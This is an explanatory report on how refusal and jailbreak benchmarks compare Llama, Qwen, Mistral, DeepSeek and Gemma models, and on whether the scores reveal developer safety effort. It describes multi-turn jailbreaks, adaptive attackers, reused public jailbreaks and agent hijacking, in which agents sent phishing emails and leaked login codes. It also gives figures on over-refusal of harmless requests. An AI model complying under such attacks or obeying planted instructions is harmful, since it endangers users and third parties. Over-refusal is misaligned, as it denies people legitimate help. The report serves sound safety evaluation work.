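# Safety differences between Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma models as evidence of developer effort

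## Open-weight models, refusal and the inference to developer effort

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Companies in the United States, China and France release language models this way. Outsiders test the models for safety, most often by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model helps with. Results can differ widely between companies. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral published a comparison in which its newest model refused 97% of harmful requests about cyberattacks, a Google model refused 84% and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 51%.

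A model's low refusal rate may mean that its developer did less work on safety. But a test measures only how the model behaves, and inferring from that how much work the company did before release takes several steps, any of which can fail.

### The five developers and their models

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, in several sizes and generations. Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma are five of the best known.

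Meta, which makes Llama, released its open-weight models in the second half of 2026 under a different name, Muse. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, came out in August (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion, followed in October (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Test results for Llama therefore describe older models than the ones Meta now releases.

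Qwen is made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Its newest open model is Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 4 December 2026). The name means that the model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), a design called a mixture of experts. Alibaba did not release the weights of its much larger Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was a change from earlier Qwen flagships.

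Mistral and DeepSeek both name their models after themselves. The flagship of Mistral, which is based in Paris, is Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights it released in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). DeepSeek's current model is V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. DeepSeek launched it in September to replace the older V4-Pro until V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026), and released an upgraded version, V4.1-Flash-1017, in October, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

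Google builds Gemma from the same technology as Gemini, its main line of closed models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma*. The models in the current generation, Gemma 4, are small compared with those in the other families. One has 31 billion parameters. Another, announced in June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026), has 12 billion and is meant for laptops.

### How a model comes to refuse

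All these developers start in roughly the same way, by training a neural network to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to refuse anything. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because in texts such as exam papers one question often follows another.

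The developer then trains the base model on example requests paired with good answers, and usually also with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that people or a scoring program rate highly. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which responds to users' requests. Developers often publish both models. Mistral's *Model weights*, a documentation page whose newest entries date from July 2025, lists "Base" and "Instruct" versions of the same 24-billion-parameter model. A tester who used the base version by mistake would learn almost nothing about Mistral's safety training.

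Safety training mostly happens in this second stage. The developer adds harmful requests to the training material and rewards the model for declining them or answering safely. The developer also has to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, or the model may learn to refuse those too, which is called over-refusal. Which requests count as harmful depends on the developer's content policy, its rules on what the model should help with.

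Developers can also work on safety earlier, by removing dangerous material from the text that the base model learns from, so that the finished model lacks the knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes early evidence that this can work, though it is still unclear how precisely it can target a harmful skill. A test that counts refusals could miss this work entirely, because a model can comply with a harmful request without giving useful information.

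A company that hosts its own model has other defences besides refusal. It can run a guard model, a separate model that screens requests and responses and blocks harmful text before a user sees it. It can also ban people who keep trying to misuse the service, and fix weaknesses once someone reports them. A downloaded model comes with none of these defences. The deployer, whoever runs the downloaded model in a product or service, may add a guard model or a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), or may add nothing. The UK AI Security Institute also points out that people can cheaply remove trained-in refusals from an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.

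Meta took some account of this with Muse Spark Open. Its model card, the document that a developer publishes to describe a model's training, tests and limits, mentions extra safety training to make the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). The same passage advises deployers to add their own guardrails. Lambert thinks the release is probably Muse Spark 1.2, an existing Meta model, with this added training, which lowered its score on a general index of model ability by about one point. If so, the training reduced performance fairly little, but that is weak evidence of how many people or how much computing power Meta devoted to it.

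### What the tests count

A model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks. Harmful compliance occurs when a model gives the help that a harmful request asks for. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, but many models comply with some harmful requests without one.

Many responses are neither clear refusals nor full compliance. A model may open with a warning and then help, or agree to help and produce nonsense. A refusal rate of 97% therefore does not imply harmful compliance in the other 3% of cases. Every test needs a judge to decide whether a response counts as harmful. The judge can be a person but is more often a model, because that is cheaper. Harmful compliance is also not the same as danger. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance measures leave out whether the information was accurate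 and whether a novice could have used it.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attack attempts, or of test goals, that end in a response the judge calls harmful. Suppose a tester has 50 harmful goals and tries each with four different prompts, which makes 200 attempts. The judge marks 30 of the responses as harmful. Then

ASR per attempt = 30 / 200 = 15%.

Those 30 successes might be spread over 20 of the goals, with some goals falling to two prompts and others to one. In that case

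ASR per goal = 20 / 50 = 40%.

Both figures are correct, and both are for the same model. Two companies could therefore report ASRs of 15% and 40% for identical models. This is one of several reasons to check how a tester measured an ASR before comparing it with another tester's.

The length of the exchange also matters. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one message and the judge assesses the response. In a multi-turn test, the tester continues the conversation and can rephrase or build on the model's earlier replies. If our tester tried the same 50 goals in longer conversations and got harmful responses on 35, the multi-turn ASR would be 70%. If a developer trained its model mainly on single harmful messages, the model could do well on single-turn tests and badly on multi-turn tests.

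### From a score back to effort

Safety effort means the staff, money, computing power and time that a developer spends on making a released model safe. Developers rarely publish figures for these for a particular model. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, which is fairly typical, mentions the additional safety training and the company's framework for severe risks but gives no figures for the staff, budget or computing power behind either. Anyone with the hardware to run a model can test its behaviour, so outsiders infer the effort from the results.

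There is some support for inferring developer effort from safety differences. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with leading AI companies to attack their safeguards, and it thinks the strength of those safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that went into them. In one comparison, its experts took ten minutes to find an attack that reliably got one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for another system released six months later. General ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097), so it does not seem to be the main reason systems differ.

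This is probably the best-informed opinion available, but it applies only imperfectly to the five families. The institute does not name the systems or publish figures on what the companies spent, and it covers models only up to October 2025. It credits the progress partly to live monitoring and quick repair of newly found weaknesses, neither of which a downloaded model has. Ruling out ability as the explanation makes effort more likely, but other explanations, such as content policy, remain possible.

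The reasoning from score to effort depends on a chain of causes:

resources → safety work → behaviour of the released model → test score

Outsiders have to infer a developer's effort from the model's attack success rate (ASR). Even if more effort always lowered a model's ASR, a high ASR would show low effort only if the other things that can raise it were absent or the same for every developer.

The same resources can produce different amounts of safety work. A company can fund a safety team whose work never reaches the released model. A small developer can build on others' work by using published methods and public collections of refusals, or by training on the output of another company's model and picking up its refusals. Google, Meta and Alibaba have closed models as well as open ones, and they choose how to divide safety spending between them. The UK AI Security Institute lists the choice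 of which systems get the most advanced safeguards among the reasons that robustness varies. A large safety budget at Google might therefore improve Gemma's safety a lot or only a little.

How safety work changes a model's behaviour depends on what the developer was aiming for. A developer whose content policy allows detailed help with security research may train carefully for months and end up with a model that answers requests another company would want refused. The same training may also have a different effect on a small model than on a very large one, and Mistral Large 4 has more than eighty times as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Release date can matter too, because a developer that releases later can use methods that earlier teams had to work out for themselves. Size and release date are therefore possible confounders, factors linked to both the supposed cause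 and the result, which can make one look like the cause of the other.

The choice of prompts, attacks, judge, system prompt and comparison models can change a score even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Mistral's comparison used only prompts about cyberattacks, and a model can be well defended on one subject and poorly on another. Mistral had also just spent three weeks on further training that improved the model's coding and defensive security work, but this can't explain much of the gap, because the preview version from before that training already refused 95%. A bigger problem is that Mistral compared Large 4 with DeepSeek's October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, in its charts of coding and security skill, but used V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had begun phasing out in September, in its chart of refusals. The 51% may be a fair result for V4-Pro, but it is weak evidence about how much work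 DeepSeek puts into safety now.

People disagree about what gaps like this one mean. Some think the gaps mostly show how much effort each developer put into safety. Others think they reflect a choice to leave moderation to deployers, as Mistral did openly when it described its models up to mid-2025 as "not tuned for safety". Still others think refusal is the wrong thing to measure in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away.

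## Jailbreak tests that compare the five families

The most complete comparison of the five families comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security software. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models, one from each of the five families and one each from Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In long conversations, Mistral's model did worst and Google's Gemma model did best, 67 points apart. Other tests support parts of this ranking and contradict other parts.

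### Single messages and longer conversations

The Cisco team first sent each model 1,024 single messages, drawn at random from a private collection that covers many kinds of threat and attack. A response counted as a failure if it contained harmful content or revealed a confidential system prompt, so the measure is a little broader than harmful compliance.

For the multi-turn test, the team defined 96 harmful goals and pursued each with five strategies, including role play and gradual escalation. The conversations averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then more than two years old, served as both attacker and judge. As attacker, it adapted each message to the previous reply.

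| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 |
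| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 |

All eight models were easier to jailbreak in conversations than with single prompts. Chang and colleagues describe a two- to tenfold increase in attack success, but the figures in their table range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

The ranking was different on single-turn prompts. Qwen did best of the five families, failing on 130 of the 1,024 prompts, and Gemma came second with 157. That difference is small enough that a new random sample of prompts might reverse it. Gemma was weaker against context manipulation attacks, where its ASR was 34%, almost as high as Mistral's 36%. But in conversations, Gemma's ASR was 60 points lower than Qwen's. Someone who saw only the single-turn results would probably conclude that the five families were fairly similar.

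Mistral had the highest multi-turn ASR and Gemma the lowest, both overall and under each of the five strategies. Across strategies, ASR ranged from 89% to 95% for Mistral and from 20% to 33% for Gemma. The order of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek between them varied by strategy.

The number of conversations behind these figures is unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 "across all models", which would leave about a dozen for each combination of model and strategy. Success rates could then only change in steps of about eight percentage points, but the published rates are much more precise (94.78%, for example). So the total can't be right as stated, unless the judge scored something smaller than a conversation. Perhaps 499 is the number per model, since 96 goals times five strategies makes 480. In that case the sample was easily large enough that the gap between Gemma and the other four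 families is unlikely to be due to chance, at least as GPT-3.5 Turbo judged it.

The choice of models is a bigger problem. The test uses one model per family, and Google's has only 1 billion parameters while the Llama model has 70 billion. The table can't show whether a larger Gemma would have resisted the attacks as well. Cisco also warns that the judge may have made errors in both directions and that repeating the test might give different results. Chang and colleagues interpret the gaps as largely a result of the developers' priorities, which the test did not measure.

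### Attacks that almost always succeed

Ten months earlier, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. They took 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each one. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The team then calculated the attack success rate per request. The assessment cost less than $50.

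DeepSeek R1 blocked none of the attacks, for an attack success rate of 100%. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might be to blame. But Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, did almost as badly, at 96%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*.

These figures are the share of attacks that succeeded against each model, so a high figure, such as Llama's, indicates weaker safety. Cisco describes OpenAI's o1 as blocking most attacks, and o1's figure in the same comparison was 26%, which makes sense only as a rate of successful attacks. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* also reports the figures as success rates, with a range of 36% to 96% for the other four models, including Llama.

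Llama's ASR of 96% on 50 requests means 48 attacks succeeded, only two fewer than for R1. That difference is too small to show that the models differ, since a model that resists 5% of such attacks would still fail all 50 about one time in thirteen. The test is good evidence that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but it barely supports the claim that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama.

R1's result also seems to depend on the attacker's ability to adapt. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, including three kinds of jailbreak test. R1 resisted 83% of ready-made jailbreak prompts and 61% of disguised requests, but only 11% of attacks in which another model kept rewriting its prompts. Against the rewriting attacker, OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted 5% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 resisted 96%. The paper lists R1 among the systems tested through a company's service, with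 any moderation filters left on, so the downloaded model might do worse.

### Plain requests and ready-made attacks

Several tests from 2026 send the same harmful requests with and without an attack. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, assessed 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. For everyday harms such as privacy violations, crime, misinformation and hate, it tested each model first with direct requests and then with five jailbreak methods. Gemma and Mistral were not in the test. The open-weight models from the other three families scored as follows:

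| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, with jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 4.33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.67% | 4.67% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.67% | 8.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33% | 30.47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

Almost every model refused the direct requests, so those results barely distinguish the families. The jailbreaks produced large differences, but the largest were between models from the same developer. Llama 4 Maverick's attack success rate was seven times that of Llama 3.3, and V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was nearly five times as vulnerable as the ordinary V3.2. A tester would therefore rank Meta far ahead of DeepSeek on safety after comparing Llama 3.3 with Speciale, but far behind after comparing Maverick with the ordinary V3.2.

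Results also depended on the subject of the requests. Llama 3.3 had looked like one of the safest models on everyday harms, but when Tong and colleagues asked for dangerous help in biology, chemistry and other sciences, its ASR was 26% before any attack and more than 50% with jailbreaks.

*aiXamine* covers newer models from Google and Alibaba, and how the models compare depends heavily on which score one reads. Deniz and colleagues scale every score so that higher is better, so a high over-refusal score means the model rarely refused harmless requests. The jailbreak score averages results from the three kinds of attack described above, while the safety score comes mostly from harmful requests made without an elaborate attack.

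| Model | Jailbreak score | Safety score | Over-refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.6 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.8 | 97.4 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

The four models' ranking on jailbreak resistance is the exact reverse of their ranking on avoiding over-refusal. Qwen3.5 resisted nearly every jailbreak but was the most likely of the four to refuse harmless requests. Across all the models in the study, the correlation is also negative but weaker (r = −0.39).

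Qwen3.5-27B had a low safety score even though it withstood attacks well. The score is an average of nine components. The model scored above 98 on seven of them but about 42 and 31 on the other two, where the other Qwen3.5 models were similarly weak. The low average seems to reflect a specific gap, or a quirk in how those two components score responses, rather than generally unsafe behaviour.

Jailbreaks can even reduce a model's unsafe responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, reports that the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when testers added jailbreaks, but the rate fell for Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Perhaps a familiar jailbreak makes it easier for a model to recognise a request as harmful. The fall does not prove that either model is safe, because it is measured only against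 the model's own responses to plain requests, many of which may have been unsafe.

### Requests in African languages

Most jailbreak tests are in English. For *TukaBench* (2026), Akinode, Li and colleagues wrote or adapted harmful requests for African settings and had people check translations into seven African languages. Some of the requests came from an existing English benchmark. Others were new, and for these the team discarded any that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 trivially refused, so the set is harder than average. GPT-4.1 acted as judge and sorted each response into one of three groups: harmful, refused, or "deflected", meaning that the model missed the point of the request, often because it had not understood it. These are the results for requests without a jailbreak:

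| Model | ASR, English | ASR, African languages | Deflected, African languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.4% | 7.9% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.4% | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1% | 15.6% | 8.9% |

Qwen did best in both settings. Gemma 3 had the highest attack success rate of the open-weight models in English and the second-lowest of these five in African languages. Its successor, Gemma 4, was much safer in English but about as safe as Gemma 3 in African languages.

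The African-language figures appear less reliable than the English ones. Akinode and colleagues asked native speakers to label a sample of responses from five models, of which only DeepSeek V3.2 belongs to the five families. GPT-4.1's labels matched the speakers' majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, and 62% of the time for DeepSeek's responses across the languages. The middle three models are about five points apart in African languages, so their order there means little.

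The team also tested over-refusal with 100 harmless requests. In English, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 48 and Llama 4 Maverick refused 46. Some of the safety in the table therefore comes from caution that also blocks legitimate requests.

### Small models

Many people run models small enough for a laptop, and tests of these models give the most erratic results. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in February 2026. They used 94 prompt injections (here, instructions that try to override a model's existing rules) and 73 longer jailbreak prompts. Another model judged the responses, and people checked some of its decisions. Many of the jailbreak runs timed out, so the last column below counts only the runs that finished.

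| Model | ASR, injections | Jailbreak runs finished | Harmful responses in finished runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.8% | 53 | 49 (92%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 52 | 36 (69%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 42 | 7 (17%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.3% | 55 | 8 (15%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 34.0% | 55 | 1 (2%) |

Llama 3.2 3B resisted every injection but failed against more than two-thirds of the jailbreaks. Qwen3 1.7B did roughly the reverse. The DeepSeek row mixes two families, because DeepSeek made its 1.5-billion-parameter R1 by training a small Qwen model on the large R1's output.

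Jaiswal and colleagues ran only the injection test on Mistral 7B, and its ASR was 0%. But the model often returned nothing, and they counted empty replies as safe. They suspect a built-in safety mechanism caused these empty replies. However, a fault in the setup would produce the same result, and a downloaded model comes without a guard model that could blank out its replies.

A second test of small models casts doubt on that zero. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven models, using direct requests and four types of attack, and had Microsoft's Phi-4 judge the responses. Mistral 7B had an ASR of 62%. The other models from the five families had far lower rates: 31% for Llama 3.2 3B, 29% for Qwen2.5 7B, 26% for Gemma 2 9B, 18% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% for Llama 3 8B. Even without an attack, Mistral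 gave at least partly harmful responses to 46% of requests, while none of the others exceeded 4%.

These rates include responses with only some harmful content. If one counts only responses the judge considered fully usable, Mistral's rate drops to 8.8% and no other model from the five families exceeds 2%. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated the judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. Niloy and Rahaman also tried a cruder judge that looked for typical refusal phrases. It put Llama 3.1 8B last, at 41%, partly because it missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes.

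### Where the tests agree and disagree

Mistral's poor performance comes closest to a consistent result. Its models ranked last of the five families on both of Cisco's measures and in Niloy and Rahaman's test. The one exception is the zero from a model that often gave no response. But these models are old; Mistral Large 2 dates from July 2024. *ForesightSafety Bench*, *TukaBench* and *aiXamine* test larger and newer models, but none of them includes Mistral. The main evidence for Mistral Large 4 is still the company's own comparison on cyberattack requests, which is very favourable. Either Mistral has improved a great deal or that comparison was an easy test, and it would take an outside test to tell which.

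No other family ranks consistently across the tests. Gemma-3-1B did best in Cisco's conversations but worst on the jailbreaks that Jaiswal and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest ASR of the six models in the *ForesightSafety Bench* table but the worst jailbreak score of the four in the *aiXamine* table. In Cisco's conversations, only Mistral did worse than Llama 3.3 70B. Each comparison follows the same model, so the developer's effort can't have changed between tests.

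Qwen did best in *TukaBench* and *aiXamine* but was jailbroken in 86% of Cisco's conversations. Cisco tested Qwen3, while the two later tests used Qwen3.5, so Alibaba may have fixed the weakness. But Qwen3.5 might still do just as badly over ten turns, since *TukaBench* sent single messages and the rewriting attacker in *aiXamine* is not the same as a long conversation.

The type of attack affects results more predictably than the developer does. Attackers that adapt to a model's replies tend to succeed far more often than fixed prompts do. In Cisco's study, Qwen3-32B's ASR was 73 points higher in conversations than on single messages, whereas the best and worst of the five families were only nine points apart on single messages. One would want to see a gap between two developers under more than one kind of attack, and with more than one model from each, before drawing conclusions from it.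 So far, only the results for Mistral's older models come close to that standard.

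## Tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models against American ones

In September 2025 the US government published a test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while a group of American models answered 8%. The gap suggests that DeepSeek did far less safety work than its American competitors, though part of it may be due to three of the four American models being closed. In 2026 the same testers found that another Chinese company's model seemed to resist attack better than DeepSeek's.

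### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, they compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 94% figure is for R1-0528, which CAISI found to be the most secure of the three, so the other two presumably did no better.

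*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives slightly different figures, 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. These may cover only some kinds of request, such as phishing and malware, but the gap is about the same size in both sets of figures.

CAISI also tested how easily agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email, could be hijacked. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, so that it follows them instead of doing what its user asked. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

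A ratio like this depends heavily on the smaller number. Ticong reports that in one task R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models, or about nine times as often. If the American rate had been 6%, the ratio would have dropped to about six with no change in R1's behaviour.

American models can also be hijacked. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. This suggests that some models are more robust overall, rather than just having different weaknesses.

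Hijacking also differs from complying with harmful requests. The user of a hijacked agent is the victim and has asked for nothing harmful, so a developer could carefully train a model to refuse malicious users and still leave it open to hijacking.

### CAISI's role and the politics of the release

President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results in openly political terms, as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The release also covered how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is separate from whether they help with harmful requests.

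CAISI has since become CAISSI, whose duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. It therefore has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the 2025 report a "political hit piece". Hartford, who makes uncensored models and so also has a stake in the argument, objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot repeat, and left out Llama, Mistral and older American models. These complaints are fair, but Hartford overstates the case by saying that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since gpt-oss was one of the four. *aiXamine* gives some support to the point about older models, because it found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was even weaker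 than R1 against adaptive attacks.

But Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. The essay includes no spending figures. Like the people criticised in it, Hartford infers something about the company from the behaviour of its models.

The politics probably affected the wording and the choice of comparisons more than the scores. Cisco had found R1 easy to jailbreak months before CAISI's report. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. The 2025 release described DeepSeek's models as more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that DeepSeek's next flagship cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

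### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered ability and cost but not safeguards. Ten days later the research organisation FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which tested the same model's safety with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. V4 Pro refused every direct request. The team then tried three attacks, which succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject area.

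One of the three attacks was a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, V3.2. It succeeded every time on V4 Pro without any changes. The other two each succeeded 99.6% of the time, and none took an attacker more than about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its compliant answers were not simply nonsense.

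FAR.AI's results differ considerably from two earlier ones for the same model. In Mistral's comparison, which doesn't mention a jailbreak, V4 Pro refused only about half of the harmful requests about cyberattacks, but it refused all of FAR.AI's direct ones. The most likely reason is that the two sets of requests differed in how obviously harmful they were. MLCommons found that jailbreaks made V4 Pro's responses safer on average, but FAR.AI's attacks almost always worked. An average over many jailbreaks can hide one that always succeeds, even though one is enough for an attacker.

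The reused jailbreak is more informative about DeepSeek's safety work than a high attack success rate alone would be. The jailbreak was public, so DeepSeek could have tested V4 Pro against it before release. DeepSeek either did not run this test, tried and failed to fix the problem, or decided that the problem was not worth fixing. But Struppek and colleagues did not test an American model in the same way, so their results provide little evidence about how DeepSeek compares with American developers.

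### A mixed result for GLM-5.2

Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI evaluated it within a few weeks and published much more detail about its methods than in the 2025 release. For the main cyber test, described in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cybersecurity tasks are legitimate when a defender does them.

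CAISI sent the requests plainly and then with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against each model. This is fairer than using the same jailbreak on every model, since one model may happen to resist a jailbreak that works on another. It is also a harder test than a single common technique, so GLM-5.2's results are not directly comparable with the 94% for R1-0528.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI also checked how many relevant details each response contained, and the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed.

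GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the task did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required it to work as an agent and develop an exploit (software that takes advantage of a flaw in another program), and counted how many steps it completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. So a model can pass a test of harmful requests and still do harmful work when no one describes it as harmful. Z.ai may have overlooked this, or may have wanted GLM-5.2 to help with exploit development because security researchers do it too.

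GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, and none of the attacks it selected hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one attack goal and one delivery method. NIST's summary cautiously describes GLM-5.2 as "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models against both jailbreaking and hijacking.

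### Bare weights and hosted systems

The comparison with American models is uneven because, according to an appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the two groups under different conditions. It downloaded the weights of the Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. The American models in the safeguard and hijacking tests were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus, all closed models that CAISI used through their developers' services. These came with whatever outer filters the public versions have, including classifiers that look for dangerous material in particular subjects.

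So CAISI tested the Chinese models as bare weights, meaning the trained model and nothing else, and the American models as complete hosted systems. This makes sense for finding out what a malicious user can get from each product. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound for open-weight models, since people can also remove the refusals from a downloaded model. But the comparison cannot show whether Z.ai or Anthropic did more to train its model to refuse.

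Some simple arithmetic shows how much a filter could matter. Suppose a filter stops a fixed share of the harmful responses that a model would otherwise give. Then

measured rate = model's own rate × (1 − share the filter stops).

If a model gave harmful responses to 94% of requests, as R1-0528 did in 2025, and its filter stopped 91.5% of them, the measured rate would be

94% × (1 − 0.915) ≈ 8%.

The American models had the same rate. A well-trained model with no filter could get the same score as a badly trained model with a good filter, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 or Opus 4 would be as weak as R1-0528 without filters.

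CAISI could probably have separated the effects of training and outer filters. For its tests of ability in the same assessment, it used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Running the 30 malicious requests on those versions as well would have shown how much of the American models' safety came from training, but the assessment includes no such test.

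FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro has the opposite set-up. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so any filters DeepSeek had in place failed to stop the attacks. The weights alone would probably do no better. But if V4 Pro had done well, it would have been unclear whether the model or the service was responsible.

### Why gpt-oss is the fairer comparison

Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss is open-weight, so OpenAI could not rely on filters outside the model to stop misuse. A safety gap between gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model is therefore much better evidence of a difference in training than a gap between Opus and a DeepSeek model.

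NIST's 2025 release gives only a combined figure, 8%, for the American models. If that is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three answered none, so the gap between gpt-oss and R1-0528 was at least 62 points. If Ticong's 5–12% is the range across individual models, the gap was more than 80 points. DeepSeek did much worse than gpt-oss in both cases, but neither estimate holds if CAISI left gpt-oss out of this test.

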